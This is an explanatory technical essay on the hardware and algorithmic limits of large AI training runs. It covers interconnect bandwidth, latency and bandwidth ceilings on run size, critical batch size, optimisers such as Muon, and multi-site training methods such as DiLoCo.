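
Most builders instead join many ordinary chips with the fastest links they can make. An H100 server joins eight GPUs by NVLink, with a combined bandwidth of 7.2 terabytes per second. A Vera Rubin rack joins 72, with 216 terabytes per second. Any GPU in the rack can use its full 3 terabytes per second to reach any other, so a job that fits inside the rack doesn't need the slower network outside.

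The links within the rack are copper, which uses little power but can carry signals this fast only a couple of metres. NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* describes a Blackwell rack's connecting spine as having more than 5,000 copper cables. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that NVLink has a tenth of the latency of a scale-up domain built with Ethernet.

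NVIDIA also projects that Vera Rubin racks can train a large model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell racks. Both racks have 72 GPUs, so this is little evidence about the value of a larger scale-up domain. Rubin's 3.5-fold increase in 4-bit arithmetic would by itself cut the number of GPUs needed to 29% of the Blackwell number.

Bandwidth falls sharply outside the rack because of the price and power use of switches and optical modules, which also limit fibre links across a whole building. Geometry is not the limit. The 72 GPUs together send 16 terabytes per second out of the rack, which about 160 cables of 800 gigabits per second can carry, and the rack's 6 square metres of outer surface have room for thousands of cables.

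Co-packaged optics, which are optical modules placed beside the switch chip, use less power than plug-in modules because the electrical signal travels only a short distance before it becomes light. NVIDIA claims that its switches with co-packaged optics are 3.5 times as power-efficient as those with plug-in modules. At 20 picojoules per bit, plug-in optics for all the NVLink traffic of a Vera Rubin rack would use about 35 kilowatts, or 15% of the rack's rated 227 kilowatts. A 3.5-fold reduction would lower this to about 10 kilowatts. Optical links could then connect GPUs in several racks using modest power, though engineers would still have to make the optics cheap and reliable enough to replace thousands of cables.

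Microsoft's two-storey halls save less delay than better optics might. If cables run along the aisles, the longest route across a square hall 300 metres wide is 600 metres. Splitting the same floor area over two storeys shortens it to 424 metres and saves 0.9 microseconds, about half the delay between two Cerebras wafers in one rack. The second storey makes cables shorter and cheaper but does not raise bandwidth.

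### Grids and switched networks

Google connects its training chips in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each row of chips is linked in a ring. Each chip has links to six neighbours and passes on messages meant for others. Two chips in an 8 by 8 by 16 torus can be up to 16 links apart (4 + 4 + 8). NVIDIA instead connects every GPU to switches, which can send data from any GPU to any other.

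The grid suits work in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, such as matrix multiplication by the methods described earlier, and it needs no switches for that traffic. It is much worse for traffic between random pairs of chips. Cutting the 8-by-8-by-16 torus in half across its long side leaves 512 chips on each side and passes through 128 links. Each chip has six link ports, so the 512 chips on one side have 3,072, and only a twenty-fourth of their bandwidth can cross the cut. A switched network of the same size can be built so that all of the chips' bandwidth can cross.

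Google's TPU 8i, its chip for running models, uses a network called Boardfly instead of a torus. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), any two chips are at most 7 links apart, compared with 16 in the torus. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* describes 1,152 chips in 36 groups of eight boards with four chips each, with direct links between chips on a board, between boards in a group and between groups. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says in ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) that the old network provided bandwidth but not low latency. Google measured up to 50% better latency after the change.

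The training chip, the TPU 8t, keeps the torus, and its scale-up domain has 9,600 chips, 133 times as many as NVIDIA's. Google connects these domains with Virgo, a two-layer switched network that covers up to 134,000 chips and has a total bandwidth of 47 million gigabits per second. That is about 350 gigabits per second per chip, close to the 400 that each chip's connection can carry. Bandwidth per chip therefore need not fall as a cluster grows to this size, if the operator buys enough switches. But 400 gigabits per second is less than 1% of the speed at which the chip reads its own memory.

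Jobs also can't use all of a network's listed bandwidth. NVIDIA says that ordinary Ethernet delivers only about 60% of its capacity in large AI clusters, because data streams collide on the same links, and that its own version of Ethernet delivers 95%. NVIDIA sells that version, so an independent measurement might show a smaller difference.

### Bandwidth and heat

Moving data produces heat, and faster links need more power. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading Rubin's memory at full speed would take about 770 watts, over 40% of the 1,800 watts per GPU that NVIDIA assumes in a June 2026 datasheet. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) puts the transfer alone at a little over 0.5 picojoules per bit, or about 80 watts at Rubin's bandwidth, so the share depends heavily on whether one counts only the transfer or the rest of the memory read too. NVIDIA has reportedly raised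 Rubin's power limit by 500 watts to 2,300. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* notes that NVIDIA could use the extra power to run the memory and links faster.

The clearest example of better cooling increasing bandwidth is the Cerebras CS-4, launched in August 2026. It uses the same silicon as the previous machine but has twice the stated arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Cerebras redesigned the cooling and delivered power from half a millimetre away, which let the wafer run faster.

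Copper's short reach creates a similar trade-off for a whole rack. To keep 72 GPUs within a couple of metres of each other, NVIDIA has to concentrate more than 200 kilowatts in a single cabinet. In *AI super-densification*, an analysis for the data-centre research organisation Uptime Institute, Bizo (2025) argues that the need to keep GPUs close together is pushing racks towards a megawatt. Longer cables leave GPUs idle for longer and waste more power, so designers accept racks that are harder to cool.

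Bizo expects cost to limit this trend before engineering does. Dense, richly connected racks improve performance by well over 10% only in systems with many thousands of processors. Most customers will not need systems that large, so megawatt racks could turn out to be a technical curiosity.

Google's training system has a large scale-up domain without such dense racks. Its 9,600 chips stand in 300 racks of 32, connected by optical switches that redirect beams of light. Google can spread the heat over a much larger floor than NVIDIA, but its chips have to pass data through many neighbours, while NVIDIA's reach one another through a switch.

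## Models of how large one training run can be

The square-cube law applies to the arithmetic of training as well as the hardware, because chips move more data per operation when they multiply matrices in smaller blocks. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices as a single block takes a billion multiplications and requires moving 3 million numbers. If eight chips each multiply a pair of 500-by-500 blocks instead, they do the same billion multiplications in total but move 6 million numbers.

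Larger training runs have to be split more finely across more chips because they can't simply run for longer. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the practical maximum length at about six months, after which the hardware and software may be out of date. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how many chips a run can use before the chips spend too much of their time waiting for data.

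### Four ways to split the work

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies the data by large matrices of parameters. In the forward pass, the tokens go through the layers from first to last and the model makes its predictions. The backward pass goes through them in reverse and computes the gradient, which is how much each parameter should change and in which direction. A gradient step runs both passes on one batch and then updates the parameters.

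Data parallelism splits the batch among groups of chips. Each group has its own copy of the model and independently processes its share of the tokens. At the end of the step, the groups add up their gradients.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into stages. Each stage passes the next one usually about 10,000 numbers per token, which is little traffic, but it must wait for the previous stage to finish. If a batch went through eight stages in one piece, each stage would be busy an eighth of the time. Engineers therefore cut the batch into $m$ pieces and send them through in turn, which keeps each of $n$ stages busy for a fraction $m/(n-1+m)$ of the time. With eight stages and 56 pieces, the fraction is 89%. A newer schedule removes the idle time entirely if there are at least $2n-1$ pieces.

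Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Each chip computes only a partial result, so the chips have to combine their results after nearly every matrix multiplication. Engineers usually keep this traffic on the fastest links, inside a scale-up domain.

Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Each layer has many sub-networks, or experts, and a small router picks one or a few for each token. Because different chips hold different experts, most tokens have to move to another chip at every layer.

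The table gives the total traffic in one gradient step when a method splits the work $n$ ways. Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the number of tokens in the batch, $L$ the number of layers and $w$ the number of values that represent each token. The last column applies the formulas to Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion parameters and 80 layers. Its developers used a batch of about 4 million tokens and split the work 64 ways by data, 8 ways by layer and 8 ways within each matrix, over 4,096 GPUs.

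| Method | When chips communicate | Numbers sent per step | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Once per step | $2N(n-1)$ | 23 trillion |
| Pipeline | At each boundary between stages, in both passes | $2bw(n-1)$ | 0.7 trillion |
| Tensor | After nearly every matrix multiplication | $4bLw(n-1)$ | 115 trillion |
| Expert | Between layers, in both passes | up to $2bw(L-1)$ | none |

Combining the methods greatly reduces traffic, because the number of chips is the product of the splits, while the traffic depends on the sum of what each method sends. Falcon's three methods together send about 139 trillion numbers per step, compared with about 1,470 trillion for splitting 4,096 ways by data alone. Tensor parallelism also becomes more efficient at large scale, since engineers can cut each matrix in both directions, and the traffic then grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find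 that a cluster with 16 times as many chips should ideally split the data and the layers twice as finely, and the matrices four times as finely.

### How the 2024 model works

Testing the limits directly would take millions of GPUs, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that estimates them:

1. The user chooses the total number of operations in the run. Scaling rules then give the number of parameters, the number of layers and the batch size.
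2. For a given number of GPUs, the program tries the possible combinations of the four methods, and the possible ways to divide each between fast links inside a server and slower links between servers.
3. It works out how long a gradient step takes, including arithmetic, memory traffic, network traffic and delay. Some of these inputs come from measurements of real GPUs.
4. It finds the smallest cluster that can finish the run in three months, and how much of their possible speed the GPUs reach.

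One of the scaling rules is the Chinchilla law, from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which implies that a model makes the best use of computing power when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each token takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter, so a model of $N$ parameters takes

$$6 \times 20N \times N = 120N^2$$

Some of the scaling rules that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume are less certain. They assume that the number of layers grows roughly as $N^{0.27}$, a pattern they found in the models of the Chinchilla study, and that the batch size can grow as $N^{1/3}$.

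These models leave out broken chips and most details of the network layout, and they assume that the router spreads tokens evenly among the experts. These simplifications mostly make the results optimistic.

### The latency wall

However many chips a company buys, some steps of training have to follow one another. This sets a limit on the size of a model that can finish training in a fixed time:

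1. Training on $20N$ tokens with a batch of $B$ tokens takes $20N/B$ gradient steps.
2. If the run lasts $t_{\text{train}}$, each step can take at most $t_{\text{train}}B/(20N)$.
3. Each layer needs at least two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one after another. A model with $n_{\text{layer}}$ layers needs $4n_{\text{layer}}$ of them per step.
4. The chips that share a matrix have to communicate after each multiplication, so each one takes at least the latency $t_{\text{latency}}$.
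5. All of these delays have to fit into the step:

$$4\,n_{\text{layer}}\,t_{\text{latency}} \leq \frac{t_{\text{train}}\,B}{20N}$$

Rearranging gives the largest possible model:

$$N \leq \frac{t_{\text{train}}\,B}{80\,n_{\text{layer}}\,t_{\text{latency}}}$$

Epoch AI calculates this for three months (7.9 million seconds), 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. The numerator is then about $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ and the denominator 0.0864, which gives about 370 trillion parameters, rounded up to 400 trillion. Such a run would take nearly 2 billion gradient steps of about 4.3 milliseconds each and use $120N^2$, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$, FLOP.

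Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated the 9-microsecond delay by measuring how long NVIDIA's A100 takes to multiply very small matrices. It never took less than about 4.5 microseconds, and they doubled this to allow for the network. In current training runs, one matrix multiplication on one GPU takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, so the delay hardly matters.

At the wall, extra chips don't make the run any faster. Chips would start to wait for one another in smaller runs, at about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, because an efficient pipeline needs many small pieces of work, and each piece takes at least 9 microseconds however small it is.

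A shortage of electricity would prevent such a run long before latency did. Doing $2 \times 10^{31}$ operations in three months would take 2.5 billion H100s at full speed, which would draw about 1.8 terawatts, more than three times the average electricity use of the United States. If chips reached Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS efficiency limit, the same run would need only about 9 gigawatts, so the latency wall could matter in a few decades.

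### Where chips start to wait for data

The bandwidth limit is much lower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that training with H100s becomes inefficient beyond about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, where "inefficient" means that GPUs run at less than 80% of the speed a single GPU can sustain. A simplified calculation that treats a server of eight H100s as one unit gives the same figure.

1. A server can do $C = 4 \times 10^{15}$ multiply-adds per second (each is two FLOPs) and receive $2 \times 10^{11}$ numbers per second from other servers. To spend at least as long on arithmetic as on receiving data, it needs a piece of each matrix at least $d = 26{,}400$ numbers wide.
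2. The server also has to read and rewrite its running total of the gradient for each small piece of the batch. To keep up with its memory, each piece needs at least $p = 591$ tokens.
3. These minimum sizes limit how many servers can share the work. A model of $N$ parameters with a batch of $b$ tokens and $L$ layers has enough work for $bN/(4Ld^2p)$ servers.
4. In time $t$, those servers have to do $60N^2$ multiply-adds, the same as $120N^2$ FLOPs. This gives

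$$N = \frac{b}{L} \times \frac{C\,t}{240\,d^2 p}$$

If the batch is 4 million tokens, the model has 100 layers and training lasts three months, the largest model that can be trained has about 13 trillion parameters. Training it takes $1.9 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP on about 300,000 servers, or 2.4 million GPUs.

A company can go beyond this size if it accepts that each chip will run further below its full speed. When the block of multiplications is split along all three dimensions, the fraction of its speed that each chip can use is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips. Eight times as many chips therefore do four times as much work. This is the two-thirds power again, applied to the surface of a block of arithmetic instead of a building.

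The result for the A100 is $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, higher than for the newer H100. The H100 does arithmetic much faster, but its memory and network links did not improve as much, so each chip needs a larger block of work to stay busy.

### How far the limits could move

Both limits depend strongly on a few uncertain numbers. A run's size grows as the square of its parameter count, so doubling the batch size, or halving either the latency or the number of layers, raises the latency wall fourfold. Training on a quarter as many tokens per parameter also raises it fourfold. A given model then needs a quarter as many gradient steps, so the largest possible model is four times as large. The run grows fourfold rather than sixteenfold because each parameter gets a quarter of the tokens.

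| Change from Epoch AI's example | Largest model | Latency wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 trillion parameters | $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP |
| 60 layers instead of 120 | 800 trillion | $8 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 5 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 1,600 trillion | $8 \times 10^{31}$ |
| Latency of 0.9 microseconds | 4,000 trillion | $2 \times 10^{33}$ |
| Batch of 100 million tokens | 10,000 trillion | $1 \times 10^{34}$ |

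Undertraining is the least attractive of these options because, by the Chinchilla law, it would give the company a worse model for the same computing power. Training on more than 20 tokens per parameter lowers the wall instead of raising it.

The next table shows where chips start to fall below 80% in the full model, for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The row for the batch rule of Zhang and colleagues comes from Epoch AI, and the other rows come from the 2024 paper.

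| Assumption for H100s | Efficient training ends at |
|---|---|
| Ordinary servers and network | $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | $1 \times 10^{29}$ |
| NVLink speeds between all GPUs | $4 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Both of these improvements | $5 \times 10^{31}$ |
| Ordinary hardware, batch size grows as found by Zhang and colleagues | $3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Ordinary hardware, batch size grows as found by DeepSeek | $3 \times 10^{33}$ |

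Growing the batch size faster increases the possible size of a training run more than either hardware improvement does alone. It requires no new equipment, but it works only if large batches still train the model well.

### How large a batch can usefully be

A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate, and adding tokens makes it more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, more tokens are mostly wasted. McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018 that an infinitely large batch would give the greatest possible improvement per step, and that a batch of $b$ tokens achieves the share

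$$\frac{b}{b + b_{\text{noise}}}$$

of it, where $b_{\text{noise}}$ is larger the noisier the gradient. At $b = b_{\text{noise}}$, the critical batch size, a step achieves half of the maximum. A batch four times as large achieves 80%, so the run does four times the work per step for 1.6 times the progress.

McCandlish and colleagues also found that models with a lower error can use larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined this with the Chinchilla law to get their rule that the critical batch size grows as $N^{1/3}$.

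Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured directly how the critical batch size grows in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text and counted the steps each needed to reach a target error. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more steps than it would if every doubling of the batch halved the number of steps. When they increased the model and its training data together, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47 power of their size. When they enlarged only the model, it hardly changed. The critical batch size therefore seems to depend on the amount of training data.

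Epoch AI gives Zhang and colleagues' law as $B = 17.75\,D^{0.47}$, where $B$ is the batch size in tokens and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For a 13-trillion-parameter model trained on 260 trillion tokens, this comes to about 106 million tokens per batch, compared with 27 million under the rule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use. However, the largest model that Zhang and colleagues trained was about 10,000 times smaller than this one.

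Later work mostly supports their law. *Power Lines* (2025) also finds that the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the law to choose batch sizes, with a slightly larger coefficient of 22.91. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) offers an explanation. If the critical batch size rises during training as the square root of the tokens seen so far, the best fixed batch size for the whole run also grows as the square root of the run's length. A run could then start with small batches and use larger ones later.

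The strongest evidence for larger batches comes from new optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into updates. AdamW, the usual one, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon updates each matrix as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions do not dominate it. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested AdamW, Muon and SOAP, an optimiser similar to Muon, on mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. Their ordinary batch was 25 million tokens. Muon and SOAP still trained well at up to 100 million, while AdamW did worse as the batch grew.

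One model scored 74.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when trained using Muon with a batch three times the ordinary size. At the ordinary size, it scored 73.7 with Muon and 73.4 with AdamW. All three training runs used the same 3 trillion tokens, so the larger batch cut the number of steps with little or no loss on this test. The model's average score on mathematics was about a point lower with the larger batch than with Muon at the ordinary size.

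These runs used about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. For a run of that size, on a model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 2024 rule gives a batch of about 10 million tokens. NVIDIA's ordinary batch was more than twice as large, and its largest was ten times as large. This suggests that the rule underestimates how large a batch can be, though the runs were 400,000 times smaller than the size at which efficiency should start to fall.

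Muon requires extra communication because the chip that computes an update needs a whole matrix, which tensor and data parallelism normally split up. Khona and colleagues assign whole matrices to single GPUs and send the updated parameters while other calculations are running, which avoids most of the delay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that companies already use Muon for large models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), Muon's critical batch size is similar to AdamW's or larger, but the model tested is much smaller, with 320 million parameters.

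There is less evidence about depth. Under the rule in the 2024 model, a 13-trillion-parameter network would have about 300 layers. NVIDIA's models with 30 and 72 billion parameters both have 52 layers, so developers do not always add depth as models grow. Zhang and colleagues found that making a model deeper or wider had the same effect on its critical batch size. Neither result shows how much quality a very large model would lose by being shallow.

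### What has happened since 2024

When Epoch AI published its summary in late 2024, the largest known training run had used about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the compute used by the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected runs to reach $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in around three years, but at that rate the 400-fold increase would take closer to four. It estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. This is in line with the trend, but at one-fortieth of the forecast size, the run was too small to test the forecast.

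The threshold will be hard to reach soon because of the electricity it requires. NVIDIA estimates that 100 megawatts can support 40,000 Rubin GPUs, so a gigawatt could support 400,000. Running for three months at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. A run of $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in the same time would need about 4 gigawatts, four times the power of the largest site now operating.

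Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that by 2030 a single campus could have enough power for a training run of between $10^{28}$ and $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, and a network of sites across the United States could have enough for up to $2 \times 10^{30}$. Overall, it estimated that runs of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would be feasible by then, which is ten times the 2024 threshold for inefficiency and a hundredth of the latency wall. The Decoder reports that it identified power and chip production as the biggest obstacles.

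Newer hardware has probably moved the threshold already. The simplified calculation treats a server as one unit, and NVIDIA's unit is now a rack of 72 GPUs instead of a server of eight. With a Vera Rubin rack in place of the H100 server, the bandwidth limit rises from $2 \times 10^{28}$ to about $8 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, so latency would become a problem first, at around $3 \times 10^{30}$. This estimate is too optimistic because it ignores delays and traffic inside the rack. The full model gave only $4 \times 10^{29}$ for H100s with NVLink speeds everywhere. Both estimates are well above the threshold that people still quote. For example, *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) repeats both 2024 limits unchanged.

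In the 2024 model, mixture-of-experts models have a threshold of $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP on H100s, higher than that of dense models. Each expert processes only part of the batch, which is one reason to expect these models to tolerate larger batches. If the router sends every token to 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes about 3% of the tokens. But Khona and colleagues point out that the layers shared by all tokens still process the whole batch, so those layers set the limit.

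Sending tokens to their experts is also harder on real networks than in the model. *X-MoE* (2025) reports that on the supercomputer Frontier, the time for this exchange was stable from 32 to 256 GPUs and rose sharply beyond that. A rack there holds up to 256 GPUs, and the researchers suspect that traffic between racks ran into congestion from other jobs. With 512 or more GPUs, some exchanges took over 500 milliseconds, tens of thousands of times the 9 microseconds in the latency wall. Those exchanges carried a lot of data and shared the network, so they don't measure the least possible delay, but they show that a busy network can slow training at a tiny fraction of the scale that the 2024 model considers. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) similarly attributes many scaling failures to how the network is built and how traffic spreads over it, not just to its peak bandwidth.

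AI companies also use a growing share of their computing for work that needs less coordination. Copies of a model that serve separate users don't need to exchange data. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and is then trained to favour the kinds that succeed. The chips that generate attempts can work separately and need only an occasional new copy of the parameters. A Vera Rubin rack could receive a trillion parameters, at one byte each, in about 0.06 seconds. The 2024 limits therefore apply only to the part of the run that computes gradients, and the whole run can be much larger.

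In reinforcement learning, the serial limit is instead the time an attempt takes. A model that writes 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second needs about 17 minutes, so three months allow only about 7,900 rounds if each one waits for the previous one. Companies can overlap the rounds by generating attempts with slightly outdated parameters, and chips at another site can then generate those attempts.

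## Training one model across several sites

Computing gradients at several sites is harder than generating attempts there, because the sites have to combine their results at every step. Companies still have a strong reason to try, since a large run may need more electricity than any one place can supply.

John Ketchum, chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some sites could readily take a 1-gigawatt data centre but that 5 gigawatts would "take some work". Large sites are hard to power, according to Epoch AI, because requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process, utilities hesitate to build lines for one huge customer that might go bankrupt, and even the highest-capacity US power lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Several smaller sites near existing power plants would avoid many of these problems.

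In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI estimated how much power one company could gather across the US for a single run:

1. US data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring this to about 90 gigawatts by 2030.
2. Uses other than AI would take about 60 gigawatts, which leaves 30 for AI.
3. The largest company might own a third of the AI capacity and start a big run with 80% of its share.
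4. That comes to about 8 gigawatts.

The growth rates are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts for several sites, compared with 1 to 5 gigawatts for a single campus. The 2-gigawatt estimate already looks out of date, since Microsoft's Wisconsin site alone should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

Epoch AI's later article on a 10-gigawatt run starts instead from the spare capacity of 23 gas power plants in the eastern US, which is 300 to 800 megawatts at each. It also cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if those centres cut their use for 22 hours a year. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses and to combine sites mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts, because more sites mean more permits, more links that can fail and more complicated software.

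### Ordinary training over long distances

Data parallelism suits distant sites best, because they only have to add up their gradients once per step. The traffic for a model with a trillion parameters, trained at eight sites, works out as follows:

1. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model trains on 20 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues' law gives a batch of about 32 million tokens, so the run takes about 630,000 steps.
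2. If the run lasts 100 days, each step takes 13.7 seconds.
3. The gradient has a trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or 16 terabits. The sites pass partial sums around a ring and then pass the totals around, so each site sends 1.75 times this amount, or 28 terabits.
4. Sending 28 terabits in 13.7 seconds takes about 2 terabits per second from each site.

Whether this is a lot depends on the link. In the table, the home internet speed comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and the 5 gigabits per second comes from a Google experiment described below. The last figure, for Microsoft's long-distance AI network, comes from company executive Scott Guthrie, as quoted on the web page *multicluster training*.

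| Link | Speed | Time to send 28 terabits |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet upload | 60 megabits per second | 5.4 days |
| Modest link between data centres | 5 gigabits per second | 93 minutes |
| One large data-centre switch | 51 terabits per second | 0.55 seconds |
| Microsoft's AI network | up to 400 terabits per second | 0.07 seconds |

Ordinary training is far too slow over the first two links. At 5 gigabits per second, 630,000 steps would take more than a century. Training works well over the last two links, and distance adds little time. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Two trips around an 11,000-kilometre loop, Epoch AI's pessimistic case for a network across the US, take 110 milliseconds, or less than 1% of the step.

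No company would split this run to find power, though, because it would need only about 35,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed, which draw about 60 megawatts with their supporting equipment. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design is a harder test. It trains a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of which are used for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, the sites must finish a step every 4.8 seconds. If neighbouring sites are connected at 6,000 terabits per second in each direction, an exchange takes about 0.22 seconds and lengthens the run by at most 5%.

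Such a link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only about $410 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks about $150 billion.

The weak point of this design is its batch of 1.1 billion tokens, a size that Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The largest batch that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model was 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each. An exchange of 0.22 seconds could then lengthen the run by up to 80%, unless the chips kept computing while the data moved. More bandwidth could shorten the exchange, but not below the 24 milliseconds that light needs to cover the distance.

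On a smaller scale, NVIDIA has trained a model of 340 billion parameters across data centres that, according to Epoch AI, were 1,000 kilometres apart. Signals took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, about twice the minimum for that distance. The chips reached 49% of their peak speed, compared with 51% at a single site, so the run kept over 96% of single-site efficiency. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the network equipment, but the result agrees with the arithmetic above.

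In all of these examples, the sites together do the same calculation as one site would, so the model should come out the same, apart from rounding. The only drawback is that training takes longer.

### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed a method for sites with much slower links. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, called it distributed low-communication training. It works in rounds:

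1. Every site starts with the same parameters, $\theta$.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for $H$ steps, with an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW. Site $m$ ends with its own parameters, $\theta_m$.
3. Each site works out how far it has moved, $\theta - \theta_m$.
4. The $M$ sites average these changes:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m)$$

5. A second, outer optimiser treats $\Delta$ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters. With the simplest outer optimiser, the update is

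$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\Delta$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $\eta = 1$, the new parameters are the average of the sites' parameters.

6. Every site replaces its own parameters with $\theta_{\text{new}}$ and starts the next round.

Douillard and colleagues got much better models with an outer optimiser that has momentum, meaning each update also moves partly in the direction of earlier rounds. The sites communicate once every $H$ steps, so $H = 500$ cuts total traffic 500-fold.

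DiLoCo is a different algorithm from ordinary training, in which every site computes its gradient at the same parameter values. In DiLoCo, the sites' parameters differ after the first local step, so there are $M$ slightly different models until the round ends. The two algorithms match exactly only if the sites exchange after every step and use plain gradient descent for both the local steps and the combined update.

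A model with one parameter, $x$, shows how the answer can change. Suppose the error on one site's data is $(x-1)^2$ and the error on the other's is $9x^2$. The total error is lowest at $x = 0.1$, which ordinary training finds. If each site instead trains alone until it reaches its own best value, one ends at 1 and the other at 0. Their average is 0.5, and every later round ends at 0.5 again. The total error there is 2.5, compared with 0.9 at $x = 0.1$. More frequent averaging brings the result closer to 0.1.

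The example is extreme, because the sites in a real run usually draw their data from the same mixture and stop long before they reach their own best values. But it shows why the emulation slowdown does not measure the drawback of DiLoCo. The emulation slowdown compares the speed of two machines running the same algorithm, whereas the drawback of DiLoCo is a slightly worse model or the extra computing needed to make up for it.

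### Early experiments and runs over the internet

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on web text, with eight workers that exchanged results every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The results for the 150-million-parameter model were:

| Training method | Computing | Time | Perplexity |
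|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary training, batch eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than ordinary training that used the same amount of computation and time. A single worker doing the same computation in sequence produced an even better one, as the last row shows. These small models were also trained on about 1,800 tokens per parameter, 90 times the usual ratio, so the comparison is weak evidence about normal training. Quality fell slowly as the workers synchronized less often, and perplexity was only 2.9% higher when they synchronized every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

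*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) is a larger study of how the method scales. Epoch AI calculates from its results that eight workers need 1.5 times as much computing as one to achieve the same result. If each further eightfold increase in workers had the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computing as a single site, but this extrapolation goes far beyond the data.

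The original method also leaves the links between sites idle for hundreds of steps, then leaves the chips idle while the whole model is sent. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) fixes this by splitting the parameters into fragments and sending them at different steps while the chips keep computing. According to Epoch AI, this and rounding each number to 4 bits reduce the required bandwidth to about a hundredth of that for ordinary training.

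Smaller companies have used these methods to train models over the internet. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. Its sites trained independently for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, then exchanged 8-bit numbers for about 7 minutes, so they spent 84% of the time computing. Epoch AI estimates that the model is about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another developer trained with a similar amount of computing around the same time, and takes this as a sign that the loss of quality was modest.

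As of December 2025, the start-up Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. It used DiLoCo and further reduced communication by having each site send only its largest changes. Lidin and colleagues published a paper on the run in 2026.

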